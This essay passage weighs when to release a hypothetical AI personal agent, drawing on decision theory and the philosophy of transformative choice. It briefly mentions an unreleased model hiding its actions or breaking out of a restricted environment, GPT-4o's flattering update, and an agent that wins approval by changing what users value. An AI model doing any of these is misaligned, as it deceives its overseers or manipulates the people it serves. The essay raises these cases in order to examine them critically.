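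Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now point to Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) also recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, along with changes to institutions and infrastructure that would make adoption easier to reverse.

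### Where the model fails

In Gans's model, a harmful technology can be worth trying because the damage is limited and stops when adoption does. If the damage, d, were 300 instead of 3, the cutoff for reversible adoption would fall from 0.49 to 0.006. Without learning it would be 0.003, so learning would still almost double the risk worth taking, but that risk would have to be tiny. If the damage could kill the people meant to learn from it, the calculation would no longer apply, because it assumes that the planner can always switch the technology off in the second period.

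The planner also needs to learn of the harm in time. In the model, full adoption always reveals a harmful technology before the second period. If the chance were only one in ten, the cutoff for reversible adoption would fall to 0.34, barely above the 0.33 that applies when nobody learns anything. With the agent, a first period of one year would probably miss a harm that takes six years to develop, and by the sixth year users' dependence might have made the agent hard to withdraw. The laboratory would have to look for early signs, such as users who stop making small decisions alone, and couldn't be sure it had chosen the right ones.

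Publishing the weights may violate another assumption, that the planner can choose x. The laboratory can publish the agent, but it can't make 46% of people download it while the rest wait for the results. If its only choices are nobody and everybody, x(1 − x) is zero either way, so learning from use is worth nothing to the laboratory. Publishing then makes sense only if it would have made sense without any learning. Adoption might be slow at first, but the laboratory wouldn't control that.

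A hosted trial does let the laboratory choose x and stop if the agent turns out to be harmful. In Gans's example at µ = 0.30, full adoption is worth 0.73 if the planner can reverse it and 0.19 if not. The gap of 0.54 is the most the laboratory could gain from hosting the agent before publishing it. The real gain would be smaller, because a hosted trial can't show what strangers will do when they modify the weights, and because closing the service would harm users who had come to rely on it.

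### Who decides that the wait is over

All these calculations assume a planner who cares about everyone, but companies have different incentives. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms which bear only part of the damage will adopt too early, and sometimes in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might be among the first to adopt because it could profit from AI-generated disinformation that would be disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a regulator can improve the outcome by letting low-damage sectors choose freely while making the most dangerous ones wait.

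Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. In that case, a tax set to match the expected harm fails because the regulator can't see what a developer believes. They propose a two-stage procedure. The regulator first permits a release or requires a trial on a limited group. After a trial, it decides whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. In their model, this gives the best result for society even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs, but the regulator's own estimates must be sound.

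Companies can also control what others learn while they wait. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that chooses between cheap, reversible patches and costly changes of direction, and decides how often to publish signals about performance and safety. The model predicts that firms will publish less just before a major change. If this theoretical prediction is right, outsiders will have the least information when an irreversible step is close.

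### The costs of delay

Waiting also has drawbacks that grow with time. In the ring road example, drivers sit in traffic for another year. Gans lists some of the benefits that a pause on AI would postpone, including better cancer detection, tools for disabled people and tutors for children who have none. The prospect of regulation can also do harm. His 2024 manuscript cites Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

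The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case against long delays in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

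To illustrate this argument, suppose that 1% of people die each year from causes that a safe superintelligence would prevent. One year of delay then causes as many deaths, on average, as a rise of one percentage point in the chance that everybody dies. A first year of safety work that lowered that chance from 20% to 15% would therefore save lives, but a fifth year that lowered it only from 6% to 5.5% would cause more deaths than it prevented. By this calculation, people should wait only as long as each extra year lowers the risk by more than one percentage point.

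Acemoglu and Lensman find that short delays lose little, partly because they add up output over an unlimited future, in which a few years hardly matter. Someone who is 80 won't live to see the later benefits. Bostrom's approach gives full weight to her interests but leaves out the people who would never be born if the risk were realised. Most of the disagreement about how much delay loses comes from this difference, and better forecasts would not remove it.

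Waiting would do less harm in the case of the personal agent, and the harms are easier to list. Lonely people would go without an adviser that might have helped them, and a rival might publish a worse agent first. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that a delay can also mean missing an opportunity altogether. If a rival's agent became the standard that every other service had to work with, the laboratory's better design might never get a chance.

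### What a slower pace would teach

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, replies that the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during it. The letter did ask laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, but six months of that work would not have shown what AI does to schools or jobs.

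Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised the question again in September 2026 in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

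Embedded evaluators could learn a good deal without a release, which would raise λ in the model above. They could see whether an unreleased model hides what it has done or breaks out of a restricted environment, and could report it even if the company would prefer they didn't. Agreements on pace would not produce evidence directly, but they would give evaluators time to finish their work and make waiting less of a disadvantage for a company that fears losing ground to a rival.

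Unlike a halt, a slower pace also answers part of Gans's objection, because society would keep learning by doing as people used the systems already released while companies held back the next ones. Those lessons would apply best to new systems that resembled the old. Nobody would find out what it is like to live with a lifelong adviser, or alongside systems that outperform people at most work, until such systems were in use.

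Delay can be valuable even if people learn nothing from it, provided that they use the time to reduce the damage AI could do. Gans mentions investments in education, social security and defences against cyberattacks. In his model, lowering the damage d from 3 to 2 would raise the expected value of one period of adoption at µ = 0.35 from −0.05 to 0.3. A government could justify a year of delay spent on such preparations even if it learned nothing new about AI, but a year in which nobody prepared or studied anything would have only drawbacks.

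The laboratory can ask the same question about its own proposals. Suppose one manager wants to postpone publishing the agent's weights for a year to run a hosted trial with 5,000 people, half of whom get the agent immediately and the other half after a year. She can say what the laboratory would learn and which results would make it decide against publishing. Another manager wants to postpone publication because the agent "isn't ready", but can't name a test, a trial or a safeguard that the year would be for. After his delay, the laboratory would have the same table as before and would have lost a year of whatever good the agent might do.

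## Whose values to use when the capability changes its users

Suppose the first manager gets her trial. At the start, the 5,000 participants rate life with the personal agent at −2, on a scale where life without it counts as 0. A year later, the half who have had the agent rate it at 6, while the half still waiting for it say −2 as before. (All numbers about the agent in this section are illustrative.)

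The 6 would be easy to use if the participants had found the agent better than they expected, by the same standards as before. But suppose they had correctly predicted that they would spend the year asking the agent for advice before asking their friends. They disliked the idea then, but no longer mind. What they care about has changed, so the laboratory faces the child-free woman's problem of two conflicting values for the same life. It should keep the agent back according to the values people hold before adoption, but release it according to the values they hold afterwards.

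### Weighing earlier and later values

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats this as a problem of collective choice. He compares a person to a university, which stays the same institution while its members come and go. The members are the person's selves at different times, and the present self is like a chief executive who decides for them all. The present self should use its own beliefs about what will happen, but it should value each outcome by taking a weighted average of the values that past, present and future selves would place on it if it came about.

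Let w be the weight on the values people hold after adopting the agent, which leaves 1 − w for the values they hold before. Release is then worth

−2(1 − w) + 6w = 8w − 2.

Not releasing is worth 0 whatever the weights, because nobody's values change. Releasing is better if later values get more than a quarter of the weight. It is worth 2 at equal weights and −1.2 if later values get 10%.

One of Pettigrew's own examples has the same threshold. Aneri can become a conservation officer, a life she values at 6 and would go on valuing at 6, or a police officer, a life she now values at 2. She knows that police training tends to make people value conformity more, and that as a police officer she would come to value that life at 18. She should join the police if her future self's values get more than a quarter ((6 − 2)/(18 − 2)) of the weight. Research that Pettigrew cites suggests that training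 causes this change in values, and that the police do not merely attract people who were already becoming more conformist.

Pettigrew draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters between a person's selves is how closely they are connected. A self can get more weight if it shares the present self's memories and beliefs, has similar values, or made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Pettigrew doesn't offer a single correct set of weights, but in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) he adds that people owe every self some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, and may owe more to selves on whom the decision falls most heavily.

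People could still disagree widely about the agent. If every year of a user's life counted equally, the ten years after adoption would outweigh the year of the decision by ten to one, and almost anything people came to like would pass. A user who hardly recognised themselves in the person they would become might give that person's values 10% of the weight. The threshold narrows the disagreement, because the managers need only decide whether later values deserve more than a quarter of the weight.

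### Third parties and mismatched scales

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves as third parties. A woman deciding whether to become a parent wants to know whether to become that future self, and counting that self as one voter among several doesn't help her much. Pettigrew answers that the selves belong to one person, which is why the present self has to consider them at all, and that she may give less weight to a self she finds alien. This won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Paul that a person ought to see her future from the inside. But the laboratory is choosing for strangers, so both the earlier and the later users are already third parties to it.

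Paul's other objection is more serious for the laboratory. The average makes sense only if a 6 from a changed user means as much as a 6 would have meant before. If using the agent has made people more effusive, and they now say 6 where they once would have said 1.5, the threshold rises from 25% to about 57%. If they instead rate everything 3 points higher than before, the true figure is 3 and the threshold is 40%. The encyclopedia cites research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as evidence that such comparisons are difficult. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics reports the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's stronger claim that averaging across different sets of values is mathematically ill defined.

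Pettigrew considers several ways to put two selves' values on one scale. One is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. He rejects this because a man who kept imagining worse horrors would raise the value of his lemon ice cream, since each new horror would become the 0 and move everything else up. Another is to find something whose value hasn't changed, such as chocolate ice cream for Aneri, and line up the scales there. That fails because a complete description of any outcome also includes whether she is a police officer, which she now values differently.

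His own solution is to have people compare differences. A user might say that her opinion of life with the agent has risen by as much as the gap she once saw between her worst job and her best one. If that gap was 8 on her old scale, her value for life with the agent has risen from −2 to 6. A second comparison, about a different outcome, fixes the rest of her new scale. Most people could probably do this, though they would have to remember what they used to value. The laboratory could make it easier by asking participants to rate a few such gaps before the trial begins, but nobody can make the comparison itself until someone has changed.

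Briggs, who in 2015 raised the problem of comparing a person's selves, instead favours, according to the Stanford entry, the preferences a person actually has at some point in life over those they would have had if they had chosen otherwise. This view doesn't favour present preferences over future ones. Someone who never uses the agent would then have no complaint based on the values it would have given them. But the laboratory's choice determines which values people actually come to have, so the laboratory can't use this principle alone to decide whether to release the agent.

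Pettigrew also acknowledges that his method can rank the same options differently depending on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes. He therefore requires descriptions that include everything any of the selves will ever care about. The laboratory can't supply these if users will come to care about things nobody has thought of yet, which is again the problem of awareness growth. Both this problem and the weights make the laboratory's result provisional.

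### Whether later approval is enough

Under a simpler rule, we would skip the weighing and consider only whether people will be glad afterwards. Harman examined this kind of reasoning in 2009 as "I'll be glad I did it". Pettigrew adapts one of her cases to show how it can fail, even though it seems sound when it persuades someone to go for a run on a cold evening. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and will not wish she had had a different one. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but that is a bad reason to conceive now.

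Harman accepts the reasoning in the case of the run. Pettigrew thinks it is always mistaken, because it compares the wrong things, and he illustrates this with two menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then eats the sorbet. On the second, the diner takes a pill that makes them hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then eats the ice cream. People who choose the second menu will be glad they got ice cream and not sorbet, while people who choose the first will wish they had got ice cream. Yet the first menu is better, because those diners love what they eat.

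A user who is glad to have the agent is comparing her life with it to the alternative, and judging both by her new values. If she says she would never give it up, she might rate life with it at 6 and life without it at 0. Or she might rate life with it at 1 and life without it at −10, because she can no longer manage alone. A product can therefore pass a test of later approval by making the alternative worse. A survey that asks whether users would go back can't distinguish the two cases, so the laboratory should ask users to rate life both with and without the agent.

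The same weakness affects the test of whether people are better off "as judged by themselves", which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed for "nudges", interventions that steer people towards a choice without removing any options. Paul and Sunstein pointed out that a nudge can pass this test simply because it has changed people's values.

Pettigrew shows that asking people both before and after the change isn't enough. He imagines someone who prefers parenthood at both times.

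| When the person is asked | Value of a child-free life | Value of being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After becoming a parent | 8 | 12 |

This person wants a child beforehand and would not go back afterwards. Before becoming a parent, they value parenthood at 128 and their child-free life at 120, but as a parent they value parenthood at 12. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the later self one quarter, parenthood is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99. Remaining child-free is worth 120, because without a child their values stay the same. Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if these weighted values favour it both before and after.

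The first half of that test provides nearly all the protection. Suppose the agent's users would give their later values 20% of the weight before they start using it and 80% once they have changed. Release is then worth 8 × 0.2 − 2 = −0.4 by their earlier weights and 8 × 0.8 − 2 = 4.4 by their later ones. Most people favour their current selves, so a product that changes its users will usually pass the second half.

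The weights in this test are those of the people who will be changed. Pettigrew requires a government to find out what these weights are or, if people have never settled them, to have strong evidence of how they would. He thinks this knowledge is hard to get, which makes the requirement hard to meet. A laboratory can risk its own money on the expectation that everyone will be glad in the end, but here it would be putting other people's characters at risk.

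### Products that make people approve of them

Later approval can also mislead when it is sincere and reasonable. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it makes sense in someone's circumstances but they would have been better off never needing it. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics gives the example of sudden poverty, which may lead a person to develop preferences that suit a poor person's life. Someone whose friends have drifted away during three years with the agent may be right to rely on it and rate it highly. Her rating shows that the agent is good for her now, but not that she is better off than if she had kept her friends.

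Counting users' later approval gives a laboratory a bad incentive to change what users value instead of improving its agent. Suppose one team improves the agent until users value it at 3 by the standards they have now and will keep. Another team leaves the agent as it is, worth 1 by those standards, but finds a way to make users come to value it at 8. If users' past, present and future selves get equal weight, the first agent is worth 3 and the second is worth (1 + 1 + 8)/3, or about 3.3. The second agent scores higher even though its team improved nothing that users cared about when they started.

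Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection, after the ancient advice to fit one's desires to the world. His example is a citizen who could fight an oppressive regime or learn to like it. With equal weights, learning to like it is the better choice if the citizen would come to like it enough, a result Pettigrew finds monstrous. His remedy is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from the present self's, measuring that distance only by values that bear on the decision. If this reduced the weight of the second agent's future user from a third to a fifth, that agent's value would fall to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, and the better agent would score higher. Making users even more devoted might not help the second team, because the weight of those future users would fall further as their values moved away from their present ones.

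This remedy can't distinguish growth from capture, because good changes in values can be large too. A resentful man whom the agent gradually helps to forgive his sister may end up as far from his old values as someone who becomes dependent on it, and the remedy would discount him just as much.

Many liberal philosophers would ask whether people endorse their new values after reflecting on how they acquired them. This test rules out some manipulation, but Pettigrew notes that someone whom a government nudged into parenthood could also pass it, since they would reflect with a parent's values. The laboratory therefore needs evidence about how the change happened that doesn't depend on the changed person's verdict, such as whether the agent offered reasons or flattery, whether it mentioned when a friend might give better advice, and whether users who disagreed with it found it easy to say so.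 The laboratory also shouldn't train the agent on the approval ratings it plans to use to justify the release.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Many users were attached to GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, and users protested again.

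Few of these people can have signed up wanting to become so attached to a chatbot that they would grieve for it, and some might have declined if they had been warned. This is a guess, because the protests show what users valued after using the model, not what they would have said beforehand. The protesters were also the most attached users, so they don't represent everyone who used the model. But their distress counts whether or not they would have chosen the attachment.

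The case shows why withdrawing a product is a different decision from never releasing it. Suppose that, for the agent's users, losing it would now be worth −4 by their new values, while by their old values life without it is still worth 0. Let p be the weight on the old values. Keeping the agent is worth 6 − 8p and losing it is worth −4(1 − p), so withdrawal is better only if p is more than five sixths. Release was a mistake if p is more than three quarters. If p is 0.8, the laboratory should never have released the agent, and should now leave it running. (Release was worth −0.4, but withdrawal would be worth −0.8.)

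A company can partly solve this problem by no longer offering the product to new users, whom it has not yet changed, while keeping it for those who already depend on it or giving them a long time to leave. This costs money, and a model with a serious fault may be too dangerous to keep running. A laboratory that plans to rely on being able to withdraw the agent should include this expense and risk in its table before the trial begins. The same expense and risk give users a reason to prefer published weights, since no company can take away a copy that someone runs at home.

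### Coming to a value by steps

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people can also work towards a change in their own values, which she calls aspiration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her example is someone who wants to appreciate wine but can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste. They have what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons based on a good they grasp only dimly. These reasons are enough to make taking a class rational, and as their palate develops, they better understand what they were after. She thinks parenthood is often similar, since many parents have spent years thinking and learning about it by the time they decide to have a child.

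On Callard's account, we don't have to choose between the 6 and the −2. An aspirant's earlier self already wants to acquire the later values, so the later self doesn't simply overrule it. Pettigrew's character Giang is in a similar position. He values seriousness above everything but wishes he cared a little more about fun, so he considers spending more time with a friend who gets the balance right. If he comes to care more about fun as a result, he will have fulfilled his earlier self's wish.

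Aspiration and drift can both happen gradually, but someone who aspires could say along the way what they were trying to become better at. A user who wants to learn to handle conflict might ask the agent to help her prepare for a difficult conversation with her sister, and find after a year that she needs less help. Another user might drift into asking the agent what to feel about his marriage without ever having wanted to become someone who does that.

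The laboratory could design the agent to suit the first user. It could offer reminders at first, make advice on personal matters a separate choice, and ask users what they hope to learn. Ullmann-Margalit similarly recommended taking smaller steps before big decisions, such as living together before marrying, because they break less with the past and are easier to reverse.

Aspiration has limits as a justification. People can aspire to something bad, and a company can suggest the aspiration itself by advertising a subscription as a way to become wiser and calmer. Experienced tasters can also tell the wine student whether she is making progress. The agent's first users would have no such guidance, because nobody has yet spent ten years with an agent and learned what doing so well would involve.

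### Who may choose for others

If nobody can describe ten years with the agent, users can't consent to it the way a patient consents to a familiar operation. But they can still agree to known terms without being able to picture the outcome, as people do when they marry. The laboratory can tell users what the agent records, who can read those records, how they can leave, and that no one knows what a decade of its advice will do to them.

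Some terms would suit users however the capability changed them. Arvan proposes, as the International Encyclopedia of Ethics describes it, that people act on principles that their present self and all their possible future selves could endorse together, and he argues that only moral principles of fairness qualify. For the agent, a plausible example is the right to take one's record elsewhere. A user who comes to love the agent would want that right in case the company closes, and one who comes to regret using it would want to leave without losing six years of memories.

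Consent at the start also has to cover a long period in which the user changes. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, arranges that only his wife can revoke it, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he is no longer a socialist and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, as if she had made the promise to a man who no longer exists.

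A user of the agent might similarly ask his sister to close his account if he ever stops calling her. The Russian's wife was protecting the peasants as well as her husband's ideals, whereas the sister would mostly be overruling a competent adult about his own life. The Stanford entry raises the same worry about people with dementia, for whom following an earlier self's instructions may be like binding one person to another's wishes. A milder option is to let the sister impose one month without the agent, after which he decides whether to resume using it. He would still be the changed person, but he would have some recent experience of living without it.

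The sister also has interests of her own. Suppose each user has four close friends or relatives, who haven't signed anything, and the agent makes life worse for each of them by 2 because they hear from the user less and the agent knows their secrets. Even if the user's later values get all the weight, the user gains 6 and the other four lose 8, for a total of −2. Pettigrew's weights can't correct this, since they apply only to selves of the same person.

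The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a duty not to interfere when others choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. That is a good reason not to give the sister a veto over her brother's choice. But this duty doesn't give the laboratory authority to change her life, because she hasn't chosen such an experience.

Pettigrew argues that a government shouldn't nudge people towards ends they haven't chosen for themselves, even if they would endorse those ends later. He thinks it is dangerous to let any institution with so much power over people's lives shape what they want, and he compares it to party propaganda in schools. A company whose agent advised hundreds of millions of people on their marriages would have power of that kind. Users can leave a company more easily than a country, but not if every employer expects them to have that company's agent.

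A laboratory can't consult the whole public about every product, and people wouldn't want a vote on a faster coding model. The case for outside approval gets stronger as a product's effects on people's values become larger, harder to avoid and harder to undo. If most people adopted the agent, publishing its weights would have effects that were large, hard to avoid and hard to undo. It would then be reasonable to ask the managers to justify the decision to a regulator or another body that answers to people who will never be their customers.

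Consent is hardest to imagine for people who grow up with the agent, because they will have no earlier values to compare with their later ones. The parents of a deaf child face something like this when they decide about a cochlear implant, usually before the child is three. The Stanford entry explains that deaf and hearing communities each offer goods that the other can't, and that someone who grew up in one may be unable to say what growing up in the other would have been worth to them. People who had used an agent since childhood could tell the laboratory a lot about their lives, but they would know little about a childhood without one, whether they approved of the agent or not.

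Some of them would have a further reason to approve. The woman who met her husband after the agent advised her to move to Leeds may have children who would not exist without the agent. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A choice can seem wrong even though the people who live with its results would otherwise never have been born, which makes it hard for them to say that it harmed them. The fact that they are glad to be alive is not evidence that releasing the agent was right, for the same reason that Deborah's love for her child would not have justified refusing to wait.

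Every school shapes people who haven't consented, so doing that can't be wrong in itself. But those people go on to shape others. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Jennifer Morton argues that students who arrive at elite universities with no wish to defend an elite may leave as members of one, and then influence the policies under which the next students grow up. A generation raised with agents would likewise write the rules for its children's agents.

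The present generation can at least let later generations compare life with and without agents, by keeping some schools and workplaces agent-free and making sure people still learn to manage without one. It can also try to leave later generations able to give the technology up. Publishing the weights would make that very difficult, while a hosted service would leave the decision to whoever owned the laboratory by then.

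## Choosing when the estimates cannot be trusted

Suppose the laboratory has run its tests and its trial, studied its earlier releases and settled how much weight to give its users' later values. Its managers still can't agree on how likely the personal agent is to lead to an outcome nobody has thought of. All they will say is that the probability, p, lies between 0 and 0.1. If that outcome has a value of −30, as in the earlier table, publishing the weights is worth

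1.6(1 − p) − 30p = 1.6 − 31.6p,

which runs from 1.6 down to −1.56. Not releasing the agent is worth 0. (All numbers about the agent in this section are illustrative.) Publishing is the better choice if p is below about 0.05, and nobody knows whether it is.

### Four rules for one range

The managers could settle on a best guess and maximise expected value. By sticking to one probability, a laboratory uses everything its managers believe and avoids contradicting itself from one decision to the next. A manager who thinks every probability in the range is equally likely would use the average, 0.05. Publishing is then worth 0.02, so she would publish. But a colleague whose best guess is 0.06 would value publishing at −0.30 and refuse. Neither can show that the other is wrong, and someone who saw only the 0.02 in the minutes could not tell whether it was based on a guess or on a century of accident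 records.

A more cautious rule is to find each option's lowest expected value in the range and choose the option for which this is highest. Unlike ordinary maximin, this rule still uses probabilities. The lowest figure for publishing is −1.56, so the laboratory would hold the agent back. Managers who follow the rule know the lowest expected value their choice could have, provided that their range is right. However, only the pessimistic end of the range affects the decision. If the range ended at 0.04, the laboratory would publish. If someone persuaded the others to extend it to 0.06, the laboratory would hold the agent back, even if everyone thought 0.06 much less likely than 0.01.

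Under a permissive rule, the laboratory may choose any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Here it may publish or hold back, since publishing is best below 0.05 and holding back is best above it. The managers don't have to pretend to know more than they do, and the rule excludes any option that is worse than some alternative throughout the range. But it doesn't help them choose between publishing and holding back, and it can lead to waste. Suppose that in January the laboratory has contracts to launch the agent and would lose 1 by cancelling. It may cancel, because at p = 0.1 losing 1 is better than losing 1.56. In February, having learned nothing, it may revive the launch, because p might be 0. It has followed the rule both times and is worse off by 1 than if it had launched in January, whatever the true probability.

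The managers could also refuse any option that might lead to an unacceptable outcome nobody can undo. Suppose they consider it unacceptable for users to lose the ability to run their own lives, and doubt that those users would recover. The original table gave this outcome a probability of 0.2, so the laboratory would refuse to publish even at p = 0, where the expected value is 1.6. The managers can apply this rule without agreeing about the catch-all outcome, and under it no number of small conveniences can justify the risk.

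But almost any product could conceivably ruin somebody's life. The managers therefore have to decide how likely an outcome must be before it counts, so they still need some of the probability estimates they wanted to avoid. A cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would lead them to treat a risk of 1.1 in 1,000 completely differently from one of 0.9 in 1,000. They also cannot tell whether an outcome nobody has imagined would be irreversible.

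### When maximin is reasonable

People often defend this kind of caution by appealing to a precautionary principle, but they use that name for very different claims. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. That rule doesn't settle how much anyone should give up to be safe, so someone who would reject an option because of its worst outcome needs a further argument.

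The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered one in 2006. Drawing on John Rawls's work on justice, he argued that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee them.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they could hardly accept.
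4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The personal agent meets only some of Gardiner's conditions. The managers have no reliable probability for the catch-all, and users' losing control of their lives is realistic and hard to accept. But holding the agent back guarantees only life as it is now, and a lonely person may care a great deal about having an adviser worth 10. The managers also can't tell whether an outcome is realistic if they can't describe it. So the conditions don't justify maximin for the agent. They would come closer to justifying it for a slightly more amusing version that carried the same dangers, because users would gain little from the change.

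*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about when to be careful. It proposes instead a set of precautionary practices from navigation, which work better together than any single rule and can't be ranked by strength. This fits much of what a careful laboratory does. It might limit the number of users, watch for early signs of harm and keep a way to shut the service down, none of which is a weaker form of maximin. But a laboratory that has done all three must still decide whether to publish.

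The reason for worrying about the worst case also matters. Some people dislike options whose probabilities they don't know, which is called ambiguity aversion. Others give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities exactly, which is called risk avoidance. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and that someone can give the worst case extra weight without considering only the worst case. Suppose a manager gives 90% of the weight to expected value and 10% to the worst possible outcome. Even with no catch-all row, she would value publishing at 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.56. She would refuse to publish even if she knew p exactly, because of what might happen to the users who fare worst.

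### Paying to keep a way back

Sunstein's version of precaution is less absolute. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who know neither how large nor how likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the payment as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information arrives.

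Avoiding an irreversible change can require giving up too much, and irreversibility alone doesn't justify giving up anything. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for a special principle of protection. The change must also be large and for the worse.

For the laboratory, the premium might be the cost of running the agent as a hosted service. If hosting costs 0.5 and the laboratory could close the service quickly enough to limit an unforeseen disaster to −5, hosting is worth 1.6(1 − p) − 5p − 0.5, or 1.1 − 6.6p. This falls from 1.1 at p = 0 to 0.44 at p = 0.1, so hosting is better than holding back throughout the range. It is also better than publishing unless p is below 0.02.

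| Rule | Publish or hold back | Publish, host or hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value at p = 0.05 | Publish, by 0.02 | Host |
| Choose the best worst expected value | Hold back | Host |
| Allow whatever is best for some p | Either | Publish or host |
| Refuse unacceptable irreversible outcomes | Hold back | Host only if users would recover after the service closed |

With only two options, the managers' choice of rule matters a lot. Once they add hosting, every rule allows it, though the last does so only on a condition. A laboratory that can't resolve a dispute about probabilities may therefore do better to look for another option than to argue about decision theory. This conclusion depends on the −5, however. If users had become so dependent on the service that closing it did almost as much harm as the disaster, the laboratory would be giving something up for an option to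 close that it couldn't use.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends extra precautions against worst cases on three grounds. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss adds to an expected value. Second, politicians may delay precautions because the costs come at once and the benefits much later. Third, risk, where people can assign probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they can't. The first two grounds are reasons to correct predictable mistakes, even for someone who maximises expected value. A laboratory manager with a launch date has much the same incentive as the politician to delay precautions.

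Sunstein also distinguishes the economic idea of preserving flexibility from another concern about irreversible harm. People mourn an extinct species partly because nothing else is valuable in the same way, even if they don't think its value was infinite. Someone might likewise object to a table that lets modest convenience for many users make up for one user losing the ability to run her own life. This objection supports considering that loss separately before adding anything up, but it doesn't determine what to do.

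Sunstein gives a more practical example, the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to discuss a project's irreversible commitments of resources. Courts have insisted that agencies do this early enough to affect the decision. A laboratory could likewise write a statement before it publishes any model weights, while the statement can still affect the decision. It would set out what nobody will be able to undo and which probabilities the laboratory's managers dispute.

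### When refusing is irreversible too

Precaution becomes harder to apply when every option might do permanent harm. In Sunstein's example, climate policy, greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But money spent on new equipment can't be recovered, and a country that turns away from fossil fuels may rely more on nuclear power, which also carries irreversible risks. Some economists have used the same idea of option value to argue for cutting emissions less. Sunstein compares the losses on both sides and thinks those from climate change justify the spending.

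Suppose that if the laboratory doesn't release its agent, a worse one from a rival might permanently become the standard, an outcome worth −20. The managers also put the probability of this at between 0 and 0.1, and think that releasing their own agent would prevent it. The lowest expected value of holding back is now −2, which is below the −1.56 for publishing, so a laboratory that followed the cautious rule would publish. If the managers instead refused every option that could have an unacceptable irreversible outcome, they might have to refuse both publishing and holding back, which is impossible because they must do one or the other.

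This objection doesn't make the two options equally risky. To justify release on these grounds, the managers would need evidence that the rival's agent was likely to spread, that it was worse, and that releasing their own would stop it. Without that evidence, the same argument could be used to justify releasing almost any product. But the laboratory also has to consider what refusing might make permanent before it can call its refusal precautionary.

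### Choosing in order to find out

Some philosophers think that a person facing a transformative choice should stop trying to estimate the missing value. Paul proposes that someone deciding whether to become a parent should ask whether they want to discover what it would be like, since they can't know what it would be like beforehand. On her view, this discovery has a value of its own, whether the life turns out to be delightful or miserable. The person can choose rationally by comparing that value with the value of carrying on as before.

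Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, accepts choosing an experience to find out what it is like when nothing else is at stake, as with a safe first taste of durian, but not for most large choices. A person who says "I joined the war because I wanted to know how it felt to fight" sounds frivolous and self-absorbed, because the war might be unjust and people will die in it. Becoming a parent affects a career and creates a person who may have children in turn.

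Bykvist reads Paul's proposal as covering only choices where values other than the experience itself can be set aside, perhaps because they are about equal on both sides, and doubts that many life-changing choices are like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that having a child for the sake of revelation leaves out any concern for the child. It suggests Paul might reply that this is a moral objection, which would apply equally to anyone who chose out of self-interest. That reply may show that the choice is rational, but it doesn't show that revelation is a good enough reason to have a child.

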